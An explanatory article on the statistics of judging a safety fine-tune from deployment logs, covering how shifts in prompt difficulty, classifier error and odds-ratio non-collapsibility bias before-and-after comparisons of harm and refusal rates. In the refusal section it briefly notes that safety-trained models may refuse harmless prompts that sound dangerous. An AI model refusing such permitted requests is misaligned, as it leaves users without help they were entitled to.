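# Which way the bias points when a safety update's effect is estimated from deployment logs

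## What a before-and-after comparison of harm rates measures

A safety fine-tune is further training that a developer gives a large language model so that it produces fewer harmful responses. After releasing the retrained model, the developer usually wants to know how much harm the change prevented. The most convenient evidence is the deployment logs, which record what real users asked and what the model answered. An analyst subtracts the share of responses that were harmful in the weeks before the release from the share in the weeks after it, and treats the difference as the effect of the training.

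Two errors distort a before-and-after comparison of harm rates. Users may send harder or easier prompts in the second period than in the first, and the software that labels responses as harmful makes mistakes. An analyst rarely knows how large either error is, but can sometimes tell whether it makes the improvement look larger or smaller. If the errors can only have hidden part of the improvement, the measured improvement is a lower bound on the true one, and if they can only have inflated it, the measured improvement is an upper bound.

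A public example is OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that the rate of responses that did not fully comply with its standards fell by 65% for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. The baseline was the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The update went live on 3 October, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. It observed the 65% fall while rolling out the safeguards and the retrained model together. It also warned that its estimates of how common such conversations are might change materially as its methods matured and its users' behaviour changed.

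### Training, logs and labels

Safety training usually has two stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the version OpenAI built into GPT-5. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers that another model has checked against a written safety policy. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Here the score is a safety grade multiplied by a helpfulness grade, both between 0 and 1, so an answer that clearly breaks the policy scores zero however helpful it is.

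Deployment logs seldom cover all of a service's traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, all from users who allow OpenAI to learn from their data. The researchers excluded temporary chats, employees, enterprise customers, traffic from outside software and anything with a file attached. A harm rate computed from such logs applies only to the traffic they include.

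A million conversations are too many for people to read, so a harm classifier labels them. The classifier is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns "harmful" or "not harmful". Some classifiers are small models trained for the purpose, such as Meta's Llama Guard, and others are general models given grading instructions. Williams and colleagues used GPT-5 itself and had it judge only the last response in each conversation. The true harm rate is the share of responses that are harmful under the policy, and the measured harm rate is the share that the classifier flags.

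The refusal rate is the share of prompts that the model declines to answer. It can change independently of the harm rate, although for older models a higher refusal rate was a fair indicator of a lower harm rate. A model trained in the way Yuan and colleagues describe may answer a question about car theft with a broad overview of known methods, which is neither a refusal nor, under the policy, a harm. A model may also refuse harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Stronger safety training can cause this, so *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) examines it together with harmful compliance. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, scored the same fine-tuned models for both harmfulness and compliance and found that the two measures did not agree.

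A lower harm rate is an improvement on any prompts. A higher refusal rate is an improvement on harmful prompts but a loss on harmless ones, so in mixed traffic an increase could be good or bad. The algebra of before-and-after comparisons is the same for both rates, and the harm rate is the main example from here on.

### The regression

Let Y be the classifier's label for a response, 1 if flagged and 0 if not. Let A be 1 for responses served after the release and 0 for those served before. Let X stand for whatever else the logs record, such as the language, the country, the product and the length of the conversation. The simplest regression is

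Y = α + β·A + γ·X + error

and the analyst reports the estimate of β. Without X, that estimate is exactly the flagged share after minus the flagged share before. With X in the equation, β compares responses that are alike in the recorded respects. A negative β means that the classifier flagged less harm after the release. Analysts often prefer logistic regression for rare outcomes, but its coefficients are in log-odds, and differences in percentage points are much easier to split into parts.

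The variable A marks a date, so β includes the effect of the new model and of any other changes around that date that X doesn't capture. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (Zhang, Bui and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a Google product that designs user interfaces. Partway through the 54-day study, the platform switched to a newer model. Among users who had none of the experimental features, the server error rate fell from 1.303% to 0.328%, a β of −0.975 percentage points in the regression above. Zhang and colleagues declined to call this the effect of the upgrade, because traffic and season had also changed.

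The most important variable missing from X is prompt difficulty (U), which is how likely a prompt is to draw a harmful response from a given model. Logs include the prompt text but usually no measure of U.

### A running example

Suppose that a service receives only two kinds of prompt, easy and hard, and that the fine-tune halves the harm rate on each.

| | Share of traffic before | True harm rate, old model | True harm rate, new model |
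|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompts | 96% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Hard prompts | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| All prompts, at the old mix | 100% | 0.592% | 0.296% |

The bottom row is a weighted average. For the old model it is 0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 10% = 0.592%, and the same calculation for the new model gives 0.296%. With the old mix of prompts, the fine-tune lowers the true harm rate by 0.296 percentage points. Hard prompts are only 4% of that mix but account for about two thirds of the old model's harmful responses (0.4 of the 0.592 points), so a small change in their share can move the overall rate considerably.

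Real rates are lower than the example's 592 per 100,000. Among the disallowed-content categories that Williams and colleagues tracked, production rates ranged from 0.1 flagged responses per 100,000 (extremism, under GPT-5) to 110.2 (sexual content, under GPT-5.4). Rates can still halve or double between models. Flagged hate content fell from 38.0 per 100,000 under GPT-5.1 to 17.8 under GPT-5.2, then rose to 39.0 under GPT-5.4. On their own, these raw before-and-after figures cannot show how much of each change came from the model.

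### Two effects a developer might want

Whether an estimate is wrong depends on what it is meant to estimate. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard notation of causal inference, in which Y(a) is the outcome that would occur if the system were set to option a. An effect is the expected difference between Y under one option and Y under another. For a safety fine-tune, there are two sensible versions of that difference, depending on whether the prompts are allowed to change.

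The fixed-prompt effect, τ, holds them still. Write h₀(u) and h₁(u) for the probability that the old and the new model respond harmfully to a prompt of difficulty u, and p(u) for the share of such prompts in some chosen set. Then

τ = Σ p(u) · [h₁(u) − h₀(u)]

In the running example, the chosen set is the traffic before the release, and τ = −0.296 points. For the same two models, τ would be −0.492 points on a set in which 8% of the prompts were hard.

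OpenAI's figures for sensitive conversations suggest how much the choice of prompts can affect the measured improvement. On test sets of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, the share of responses falling short dropped from 73% to 8% for mental health (a relative fall of 89%), from 23% to 9% for self-harm (61%) and from 50% to 3% for emotional reliance (94%). OpenAI estimated the corresponding relative falls in live traffic at 65%, 65% and about 80%. Both sets of figures could be correct, since OpenAI selected test conversations that were likely to go wrong.

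The total deployment effect lets users react. People may give up on a request that the new model keeps refusing, or may rephrase it until something works. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, allows for a similar response to better models, in which users move their work toward the tasks that improved. Let p₁(u) be the mix of prompts that users send to the new model, and p₀(u) the mix they would have sent in the same weeks had the old model stayed. The total deployment effect is

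Σ p₁(u) · h₁(u) − Σ p₀(u) · h₀(u)

Suppose refusals discourage some users, and this alone lowers the share of hard prompts from 4% to 3%. The new harm rate is then 0.03 × 5% + 0.97 × 0.1% = 0.247%, and the total deployment effect is −0.345 points, a larger reduction than the fixed-prompt effect of −0.296 points.

Which effect to use depends on the decision. A team choosing between two training recipes, or deciding whether to apply the same recipe to the next model, needs the fixed-prompt effect, because it describes the models themselves. Someone assessing whether the release reduced the harm users face needs the total deployment effect. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in medicine, between the effect of being assigned a treatment, which suits a health authority deciding whether to start a screening programme,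 and the effect of following it, which suits a patient deciding whether to be screened.

Some changes in traffic are not caused by the fine-tune and so belong to neither effect. Tribbia lists marketing campaigns, press coverage and seasonal swings in demand as things that tend to coincide with a model launch. If the share of hard prompts falls because the school term has ended, the resulting drop in harm is an error in the estimate of either effect. If the new model discourages hard prompts, the resulting drop is part of the total deployment effect but an error in the estimate of the fixed-prompt effect.

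### Bias, and why nobody ran the trial

The bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the chosen target:

bias = E[estimate of β] − target

The expectation averages over chance, so bias remains however large the sample is. Frauen and colleagues give the example of an automated judge that favours long answers. Labelling more examples makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

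*Assessing risk of bias in a non-randomized study* (Sterne, Hernán and colleagues, 2024) defines bias by comparison with a hypothetical trial that is very large, has no flaws, randomises the same participants and addresses the same question. The trial need not be feasible. For the fixed-prompt effect, it would randomly assign each incoming prompt to the old or the new model, without giving users time to adapt. For the total deployment effect, it would randomly assign each user to one of the models and keep them on it long enough for their habits to change.

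A developer could run something close to this, and developers do randomise. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 describes small tests before launch in which some users receive the new model. Zhang and colleagues randomised their own design feature across 3.39 million tasks. The model upgrade in the middle of their study was not randomised, and that seems to be common.

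One reason a developer might not keep a control group on the old model is that doing so means maintaining two systems. Tribbia reports that many companies will not tolerate the operational trouble and the inconsistent product. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, add that randomising the choice of model disrupts the user's experience, which keeps such experiments small. A developer who has found a dangerous behaviour also wants to give everyone the fix at once. And withholding a safety update, unlike withholding a faster or cheaper model, leaves the control group using a model that the developer believes is more harmful.

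The tests OpenAI describes covered thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If a regulator asks six months later about a kind of harm that nobody was tracking, the old model may no longer be in service, leaving only the logs as evidence.

### Upward, downward and toward zero

People describe the direction of a bias in two ways that are easy to confuse. A bias is upward if the estimate is on average higher than the target, and downward if it is lower. Since a negative effect means less harm, an upward bias always makes the fine-tune look worse than it was, and a downward bias always makes it look better. A bias is toward zero if the estimate is smaller in size than the target, whatever the sign. The table shows the possibilities for a fine-tune that lowered harm by 0.296 points and for one that raised it by the same amount.

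| True effect (points) | Average estimate (points) | Upward or downward | Toward or away from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.296 | −0.148 | Upward | Toward |
| −0.296 | −0.444 | Downward | Away |
| +0.296 | +0.148 | Downward | Toward |
| +0.296 | +0.444 | Upward | Away |

Some errors, such as those from a shift in the mix of prompts, add a fixed amount to the estimated change in the harm rate. An error that adds 0.1 points biases the estimate upward whether the fine-tune reduced or increased harm, so an analyst can state its direction without knowing the true effect. Other errors, such as those from a classifier with constant error rates, shrink the estimate toward zero. An error that halves every estimate biases it upward if the fine-tune reduced harm and downward if it increased harm. To say whether such an error makes the fine-tune look better or worse, the analyst must already know whether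 the fine-tune worked, which is what the comparison was meant to find out.

A bias toward zero can still reverse the sign of an estimate. An error that halves the estimate keeps its sign, but an additive error of +0.4 points turns a true effect of −0.296 into +0.104. The result is closer to zero, yet it would lead the developer to conclude that a successful fine-tune increased the harm rate.

Medical reviewers use both descriptions for this reason. Higgins and colleagues note that when many patients in a trial switch to the other treatment, the estimated effect of adhering to treatment may move toward zero. An assessor who knows which treatment a patient received, however, may favour one treatment and so push the estimate up or down. They advise reviewers who have no clear rationale for a direction to leave the answer blank.

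## How a change in prompt difficulty biases the comparison

Omitted variable bias arises when an analyst leaves out something that affects the outcome and also differs between the groups being compared. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, give the example of comparing programming languages by the quality of the programs people write in them. If skilled programmers prefer one language, an analyst with no data on skill will credit the language with some of the effect of the programmers' skill. In a before-and-after comparison of harm rates, the two models correspond to the languages and prompt difficulty to skill.

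According to Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, researchers facing this problem for many years had no better option than to work out the direction of the bias, short of switching to a different method. Working out the direction also takes less information than working out the size. Suppose for now that the classifier makes no mistakes, so the measured harm rate equals the true one.

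### The formula in a linear model

Let H be 1 if a response is truly harmful and 0 if not. Suppose that the model, the difficulty of the prompt and the recorded variables X each add a fixed amount to the chance of harm:

H = α + τ·A + γ·U + λ·X + e

The symbol γ now stands for how much a one-unit rise in difficulty raises the harm rate, and the coefficient on X is now λ. The term e is leftover variation uncorrelated with A, U or X. The equation also assumes that the fixed-prompt effect τ is the same for every prompt.

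The logs lack U, so nobody can fit this equation. To find out what a regression without U estimates, write down how difficulty itself differs between the two periods:

U = κ + δ·A + ρ·X + v

Here δ is the change in mean difficulty among prompts that are alike in the recorded respects, and v is whatever part of difficulty A and X fail to predict. Substituting this expression for U into the equation for H and collecting terms gives

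H = (α + γκ) + (τ + γδ)·A + (λ + γρ)·X + (γv + e)

The last bracket has no correlation with A or X, so an ordinary regression of H on A and X recovers the other brackets. The analyst therefore reports, apart from chance error,

estimate = τ + γδ

and the traffic-shift bias B is γδ. Basu (2018), in *When Can We Determine the Direction of Omitted Variable Bias*, proves the same result in matrix form for any number of omitted variables.

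The bias γδ does not depend on the true effect τ. If harder prompts produce more harm, γ is positive and the bias has the same sign as δ, so harder traffic biases the estimate upward and easier traffic biases it downward.

The direction of the bias depends on the change in difficulty that remains after accounting for X, which can differ from the change in the traffic as a whole. For example, a service might have a website and an app. Before the release, 2% of website prompts and 10% of app prompts are hard, and the website supplies three quarters of the traffic, so 4% of all prompts are hard. Afterwards, the shares fall to 1.5% on the website and 9% in the app, but the app now supplies three quarters of the traffic, so the overall hard share rises to 7.1%. In a regression without X, δ is positive and the bias is upward. In a regression that includes the product (website or app) as X, δ is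 negative because prompts became easier within each product, so the bias is downward even though the traffic as a whole became harder.

The coefficient on X changes too, from λ to λ + γρ. Diegert and colleagues stress that control variables usually correlate with the omitted ones, as parents' education does with a child's ability in studies of wages. If users of one language tend to send harder prompts, the coefficient for that language will include some of the effect of difficulty, so it won't measure the effect of the language alone. This doesn't bias the estimate for A as long as δ is zero.

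### When difficulty matters more for one model than the other

*Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (Sullivan and VanderWeele, 2021) states that the simple product γδ assumes the omitted variable has the same effect on the outcome in both groups. The running example violates this assumption, because going from an easy prompt to a hard one raises the harm rate by 9.8 percentage points under the old model (from 0.2% to 10%) but by only 4.9 points under the new one (from 0.1% to 5%). If a regression allows only a single γ, its estimate would fall between these two values.

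An exact formula needs no straight lines. Keep h₀(u) and h₁(u) for the old and the new model's harm rates at difficulty u and p₁(u) for the mix of prompts after the release, and let q(u) be the mix before it. The before-and-after difference is

Σ p₁(u)·h₁(u) − Σ q(u)·h₀(u)

If the target is the fixed-prompt effect on the old traffic, τ = Σ q(u)·[h₁(u) − h₀(u)]. Subtracting it from the difference cancels the terms in h₀ and leaves

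B (old traffic) = Σ p₁(u)·h₁(u) − Σ q(u)·h₁(u)

This is the average of the new model's harm curve over the later prompts, minus its average over the earlier ones. If the target is instead the effect on the new traffic, the terms in h₁ cancel and the same expression remains with the old model's curve:

B (new traffic) = Σ p₁(u)·h₀(u) − Σ q(u)·h₀(u)

The effect on the old traffic goes with the new model's curve when we imagine the model changing before the prompts. While the prompts stay the same, harm changes by the effect on the old traffic. The prompts then change with the new model in place, so its curve determines how much further harm changes. If the prompts change first instead, the effect on the new traffic goes with the old model's curve.

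VanderWeele and Arah (2011), in *Unmeasured Confounding for General Outcomes, Treatments, and Confounders*, proved both formulas in a general form that allows for recorded covariates by doing the calculation within each group of similar prompts and then averaging. They note that their result for a yes-or-no outcome with no covariates reduces to one Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 on the difference between two rates.

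The table applies the formulas to the running example. Every row uses the same models and the same harm rate before the release (0.592%), and only the share of hard prompts after the release varies.

| Hard share after | Harm rate after | Before-and-after difference (points) | Bias, if the target is the old traffic | Bias, if the target is the new traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.198% | −0.394 | −0.098 | −0.196 |
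| 4% (no shift) | 0.296% | −0.296 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.590% | −0.002 | +0.294 | +0.588 |
| 12% | 0.688% | +0.096 | +0.392 | +0.784 |

If the share of hard prompts rises from 4% to 10%, a fine-tune that halved the harm rate on every prompt appears to have had no effect. If the share rises to 12%, the fine-tune appears to have raised the harm rate by about a sixth. If the share falls to 2%, it appears to have cut the harm rate by two thirds.

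The bias is twice as large when estimating the fine-tune's effect on the new traffic as on the old, because difficulty affects the old model's harm twice as much as the new model's. With 10% hard prompts, the fine-tune lowers harm by 0.590 points on the new traffic and 0.296 on the old. The before-and-after difference is −0.002, which understates both reductions.

VanderWeele and Arah also use such calculations in reverse to find how large a hidden difference would have to be to account for a whole result. In one of their examples, 67% of heart patients had relief from symptoms after bypass surgery, compared with 36% after drug treatment. An unmeasured characteristic could explain the entire 31-point gap if it raised the chance of relief by 51.7 percentage points and were 60 percentage points more common among the surgical patients. They considered this unlikely after adjustment for 74 recorded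 variables.

If the fine-tune had done nothing, the share of hard prompts would have had to fall by 4.02 percentage points to produce the table's drop in harm rate from 0.592% to 0.198%. That is impossible because the share started at 4%, so at least a little of the improvement must be real. The share would only have had to rise by about one point to produce the apparent increase to 0.688%, so that increase is very weak evidence against the fine-tune.

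This calculation uses the harm rates on easy and hard prompts, which an analyst working from real logs may not have. *Bounding the Risk Difference Bias Given Incomplete Parameters* (Arah, 2026) derives limits on the bias when one input is missing. If the analyst knows that the hard share rose from 4% to 10% and that hard prompts lead to harm more often, but not how much more often, the bias lies between zero and 6 percentage points. It reaches 6 points only if every hard prompt leads to harm and no easy prompt does. This upper limit is about twenty times the true effect in the example, so it is useless for estimating the size of the bias, but the lower limit of zero still establishes its direction.

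For the total deployment effect, only the changes in traffic that would have happened anyway cause bias:

bias = Σ p₀(u)·h₀(u) − Σ q(u)·h₀(u)

where p₀(u) is again the later mix had the old model stayed. The direction can differ from that for the fixed-prompt effect, even in the same logs. Suppose that a newly popular trick would have raised the hard share from 4% to 6%, but that refusals discouraged so many users that it actually fell to 3%. The measured difference is −0.345 points. As an estimate of the effect on the old traffic (−0.296), it has a downward bias of 0.049 and flatters the fine-tune. As an estimate of the total deployment effect (−0.541), it has an upward bias of 0.196 and undersells it.

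### What has to be true for the direction to be certain

With more than two levels of difficulty, "the traffic became harder" is ambiguous. Two conditions together determine the direction of the bias. First, harm must never fall as difficulty rises. Second, for every difficulty level u, the share of prompts at least that difficult must be no smaller after the release than before, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance.

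To see why the conditions suffice, number the levels from the easiest, u₁, to the hardest, u_K. An average harm rate equals the rate at the easiest level plus a contribution from each step up the scale, and the contribution of a step is its height times the share of prompts that are at or beyond it. The rate at the easiest level is the same in both periods and cancels, leaving

B = Σ [h(u_k) − h(u_{k−1})] · [S_after(u_k) − S_before(u_k)], summed over k = 2, …, K

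where S(u) is the share of prompts at least as difficult as u, and h is whichever model's curve the target calls for. If harm never falls with difficulty, the first factor is never negative. If the distribution moves upward, neither is the second. Every term is then zero or positive, and so is the bias. If the distribution moves downward, every term is zero or negative.

A rise in average difficulty isn't enough. Consider three kinds of prompt, which score 0, 5 and 10 on some scale of difficulty.

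| | Difficulty score | Share before | Share after | Harm rate, old model | Harm rate, new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0 | 90% | 80% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Medium | 5 | 6% | 18% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 10 | 4% | 2% | 10% | 5% |

Although average difficulty rises from 0.7 to 1.1 and harm rises with difficulty under both models, the bias on the old traffic is negative, at −0.086 points, so the measured difference of −0.388 overstates the true effect of −0.302. The bias is negative because the share of hard prompts has fallen by 2 points, and the step from medium to hard adds 4.8 points of harm. This outweighs the 10-point rise in the share of prompts that are medium or hard, since the step from easy to medium adds only 0.1 points of harm.

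When the distribution of prompt difficulty doesn't shift consistently in one direction, the direction of the bias depends on the shape of the harm curve. If the share of prompts above some difficulty level moved against the general trend, a harm curve that rises almost entirely at that level can reverse the bias. An analyst who has only an average difficulty score for each week should therefore check the upper tail of the distribution before claiming a direction.

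Arah gives a slightly different condition for an upward bias, which compares each category of prompt with one chosen as the reference. The bias cannot be negative if every other category is at least as harmful as the reference and no less common after the release than before. The other categories don't have to be ranked against each other, which helps when they are topics with no natural order. But the condition is stricter in another way. If the shares of easy, medium and hard prompts go from 90%, 7% and 3% to 88%, 6% and 6%, the condition fails with easy prompts as the reference, because medium prompts have become rarer. The bias is still positive, because the combined share of medium and hard prompts has risen from 10% to 12% and the share of hard prompts from 3% to 6%.

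Harm may not rise with difficulty for the new model, because prompts that were hard for the old model may not be hard for the new one. Suppose that the hard prompts in the running example all use one jailbreak, a wording that gets round safety training, and that the fine-tune targets it. The old model's harm rate on these prompts was 10%, and the new model's is 0.05%, below its 0.1% on easy prompts. If the hard share now rises from 4% to 10%, the bias on the old traffic is −0.003 points, which is negligible and opposite to the expected direction. On the new traffic it is +0.588 points, because the old model's harm rate still rises steeply with difficulty. After a successful fine-tune of this kind, the shift hardly affects the comparison as an estimate of what the fine-tune did for last month's users, but makes it badly misleading for this month's.

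### Why harder traffic looks worse for refusals than for harm

The formulas also apply to refusal rates, with a refusal curve in place of the harm curve. Suppose the old model refuses 1% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, and the new model refuses 2% and 70%. At the old mix, the refusal rate rises from 2.96% to 4.72%, a true effect of +1.76 points. If the hard share rises to 10% at the same time, the measured rate after the release is 8.80% and the apparent effect is +5.84 points.

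Harder traffic biases the estimated effects on harm and refusals upward. Since safety training usually lowers harm and raises refusals, this bias hides the fall in harm and exaggerates the rise in refusals. With 10% hard prompts, a developer would see an unchanged harm rate and a refusal rate that had nearly tripled, and might well withdraw a fine-tune that had halved harm on every kind of prompt. If traffic gets easier instead, both biases reverse. With 2% hard prompts, harm appears to fall by two thirds while refusals rise by only 0.40 points.

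This pattern depends on the model refusing hard prompts more often than easy ones. This holds for most requests that look dangerous, but a well-disguised request may be hard because the model doesn't recognise it. If the growth in hard traffic consists of disguised requests, γ is positive for harm but may be negative for refusals, in which case the shift also hides part of the increase in refusals.

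### Several unmeasured causes at once

Prompt difficulty has so far been a single quantity. In practice it combines the topic, the phrasing, the language, the user's persistence and much else, and these need not move together. With M omitted variables, the linear formula becomes a sum:

B = γ₁δ₁ + γ₂δ₂ + … + γ_Mδ_M

Basu points out that if some of these products are positive and others negative, the direction of the bias depends on their sizes, which researchers seldom know. If the signs were random, the chance that the products for ten omitted variables all had the same sign would be about 1 in 500. Basu concludes that researchers should avoid arguments about the direction of omitted variable bias altogether. He also criticises the habit of combining several omitted variables under one name, as labour economists do when they call everything missing from a wage regression "ability".

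Basu's conclusion seems too strong for deployment logs. The signs aren't random, and an analyst can often argue that the main omitted properties all raise harm and all became more common, for instance after someone published a jailbreak. However, Basu (2020), in *Bias of OLS Estimators due to Exclusion of Relevant Variables*, shows that adding some of the missing variables does not necessarily reduce the bias while others remain missing. Suppose that topic contributes +0.3 points to the bias and phrasing −0.3, and that the two are unrelated. The comparison is unbiased when both are missing, but recording only the topic leaves a bias of −0.3 points.

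Calling everything "difficulty" is also more defensible than calling everything "ability", provided that difficulty is defined exactly. Let the difficulty u of a prompt be the old model's probability of responding to it harmfully. The old model's harm curve is then the straight line h₀(u) = u, so the bias on the new traffic equals the change in average difficulty, however many properties of a prompt affect its difficulty. This definition doesn't make the direction of the bias any easier to guess, since someone must still find out whether the old model would have done more harm on the later prompts. The equality also may not hold for the bias on the old traffic, which depends on the new model's probabilities.

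Causal graphs offer a more systematic way to reason about several causes. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second, and a plus or minus sign on the arrow shows whether increasing the first raises or lowers the second. Calendar time determines which model serves a prompt and also influences the prompt's difficulty, which affects harm. The path from the model back through time and difficulty to harm creates a non-causal association between the model and harm, and multiplying the signs along this path gives the apparent direction of the bias.

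*Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs and the Direction of Unmeasured Confounding Bias* (VanderWeele, Hernán and Robins, 2008) gives conditions under which this multiplication is valid. With one unmeasured confounder, it is valid if the average of each variable the confounder affects never falls, or never rises, as the confounder increases. For logs, this means that as difficulty increases, the harm rate must never fall, and neither must the proportion of prompts at each difficulty that come from after the release. These conditions imply that the whole distribution of difficulty moves upward after the release. With several unmeasured confounders, the signs of average effects are enough only if the confounders are independent of one another given the recorded variables. Otherwise, the researcher needs stronger assumptions about how each variable affects whole distributions.

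Intuition about the direction of the bias can fail when the confounders are related. Suppose a prompt can have a dangerous topic, jailbreak wording, both or neither. The new model's harm rate is 0.1% with neither, 0.2% with only one and 5% with both.

| | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 94% | 88% |
| Dangerous topic only | 1% | 5% |
| Jailbreak wording only | 1% | 5% |
| Both | 4% | 2% |

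Dangerous topics rose from 5% of prompts to 7%, as did jailbreak wordings, and neither property ever lowers harm. The new model's harm rate still falls from 0.298% on the earlier prompts to 0.208% on the later ones, so the estimate of the update's effect on the earlier traffic has a bias of −0.090 percentage points. The rate falls because the two properties are dangerous mainly in combination, and the combination became rarer. Multiplying the sign of each property's change by the sign of its effect on harm would wrongly predict an upward bias, as would a linear formula with a separate positive term for each property. That prediction would have been right if the properties had occurred independently of each other in both periods, because the growth of each would then have made the combination more common.

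Adjusting for something that the fine-tune changed can also bias the estimate. Sullivan and VanderWeele simulated 20,000 observations in which an exposure affects an outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable, while an omitted variable affects the intermediate variable and the outcome. Each of these effects was 0.6, but a regression that included the intermediate variable underestimated the direct effect, at 0.44. The exposure and the omitted variable both raise the intermediate variable, so among observations with the same intermediate value, those with higher exposure tend to have lower values of the omitted variable.

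Conversation length could cause this problem in deployment logs. If the new model shortens conversations by refusing, while people with hard requests tend to persist, then a ten-turn conversation after the release probably involves a harder request than a ten-turn conversation before it. Including length in X then makes δ positive and biases the estimate upward, even if users send the same opening prompts in both periods.

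### Why odds ratios move even when traffic does not

All of these results concern differences between rates, but many analysts use logistic regression, in which the coefficient on A is the logarithm of an odds ratio. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds after the release divided by the odds before it. If difficulty has the same distribution in both periods, omitting it doesn't bias the coefficient in a linear regression, but it still changes the coefficient in a logistic regression.

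Statisticians call this property non-collapsibility. *Making apples from oranges* emphasises that it affects even a flawless randomised trial of unlimited size, whenever the omitted variable predicts the outcome. *Covariate Adjustment in Bayesian Adaptive Randomized Controlled Trials* (2022) gives an example with two equally large groups of patients. Treatment raises the odds of the outcome from 1 to 5 in one group and from 10 to 50 in the other, so the odds ratio is 5 in each. The corresponding probabilities rise from 50% to 83.3% in the first group and from 90.9% to 98.0% in the second. Averaged over everyone, the probability rises from 70.5% to 90.7%, which is an odds ratio of only 4.1, even though the treated and untreated patients differ only in treatment. The pooled odds ratio is lower because odds are a curved function of probability, so the odds of an average probability differ from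 the average of the odds.

The refusal rates used above show the same thing in a deployment. With the hard share at 4% in both periods, the odds ratio for the new model is 2.02 on easy prompts and 2.33 on hard ones, but 1.62 on all prompts together, which is below both. The common assumption that odds ratios behave like ratios of rates for uncommon events fails here. Only 3% to 5% of all prompts are refused, but refusals are very common among the hard prompts, which account for most of them.

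For harm in the running example, the distortion is negligible. The odds ratio is 0.500 on easy prompts, 0.474 on hard ones and 0.499 overall. *Rothman diagrams* (2023) explains that non-collapsibility alone makes a large difference only when the effect within each group is far from zero and the groups differ greatly in risk. Non-collapsibility pulls the pooled odds ratio toward 1 but never past it. If the treatment has no effect in any group, the pooled and group odds ratios are all exactly 1, according to *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2024).

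Because of this pull toward zero, harder traffic doesn't always bias the odds ratio upward. Suppose the share of hard prompts rises from 4% to 5%. The difference in refusal rates is then 2.44 points instead of the true 1.76, an upward bias, as the formula predicts. But the pooled odds ratio is 1.87, lower than the odds ratio on either kind of prompt. Harder traffic has raised it from 1.62, but not enough to offset the pull toward 1. Even a change that leaves average difficulty the same can shift the pooled odds ratio, which generally depends on the full distribution of the omitted variable, as *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) notes.

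Non-collapsibility also undermines a common test for confounding, in which the analyst adds a variable to the regression and checks whether the estimate moves. *Collapsibility in case-control studies* warns that an odds ratio may move even without confounding. A developer who added a difficulty score to a logistic regression of refusals could see the odds ratio rise from 1.62 to more than 2 and wrongly conclude that traffic had shifted, when the mix of prompts was identical in both periods.

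Analysts who want a relative measure can avoid this by dividing one rate by the other. VanderWeele and Arah give a formula for the resulting ratio when the omitted variable has two levels and multiplies the risk by the same factor g in both groups. The measured ratio equals the true ratio times

[1 + (g − 1)·s_after] / [1 + (g − 1)·s_before]

where s is the share of hard prompts. In the running example, g is 50 under both models. When the hard share goes from 4% to 10%, the factor is 5.90/2.96, or 1.99, which turns a true ratio of 0.50 into a measured one of 0.997. Like γδ, the factor does not involve the true effect. It exceeds 1 whenever hard prompts are riskier and have become more common.

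## How prompt difficulty shifts, and how far adjusting for it helps

Harder prompts bias the estimated change in harm upward and easier ones bias it downward, so an analyst needs to know which way difficulty shifted. Alternatively, the analyst can compare prompts that look equally difficult, but the available measures of difficulty are rough, so this usually removes only part of the bias.

### Rates that change while the model does not

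Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, analysed 354,127 English conversations with 15 models from two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration site where visitors chose among models, and WildChat comes from a site that offered free access to OpenAI's models in return for permission to publish the conversations. The study estimates how a refusal affects the user, not how a fine-tune affects a model, but its data are still useful for studying traffic because WildChat records the date and the exact version of the model that answered.

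In conversations whose opening prompt a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, one fixed version of GPT-4-Turbo refused 8.4% of requests in November 2023 and 25.4% in March 2024. The sampling settings were the same in nearly all of these conversations. If a developer had released a fine-tune in the middle of this period, someone comparing refusal rates before and after the release could have credited it with much of this 17-point rise, which happened without any retraining.

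Kireyev attributes the rise to the prompts. Adding the date to a statistical model that predicted refusals from a prompt's content and risk score barely improved its accuracy. But the 36,410 conversations came from only 4,483 internet addresses, and 93% of the conversations came from addresses that appear more than once. A few persistent users could shift this rate far more easily than they could at a service with millions of users. Some users may also have switched to a newer version of GPT-4-Turbo, which entered WildChat in January 2024.

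Williams and colleagues found a similar instability in ChatGPT. The median variation in weekly misbehaviour rates was larger within a single GPT-5-series release than between adjacent releases. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between releases was larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with a new model.

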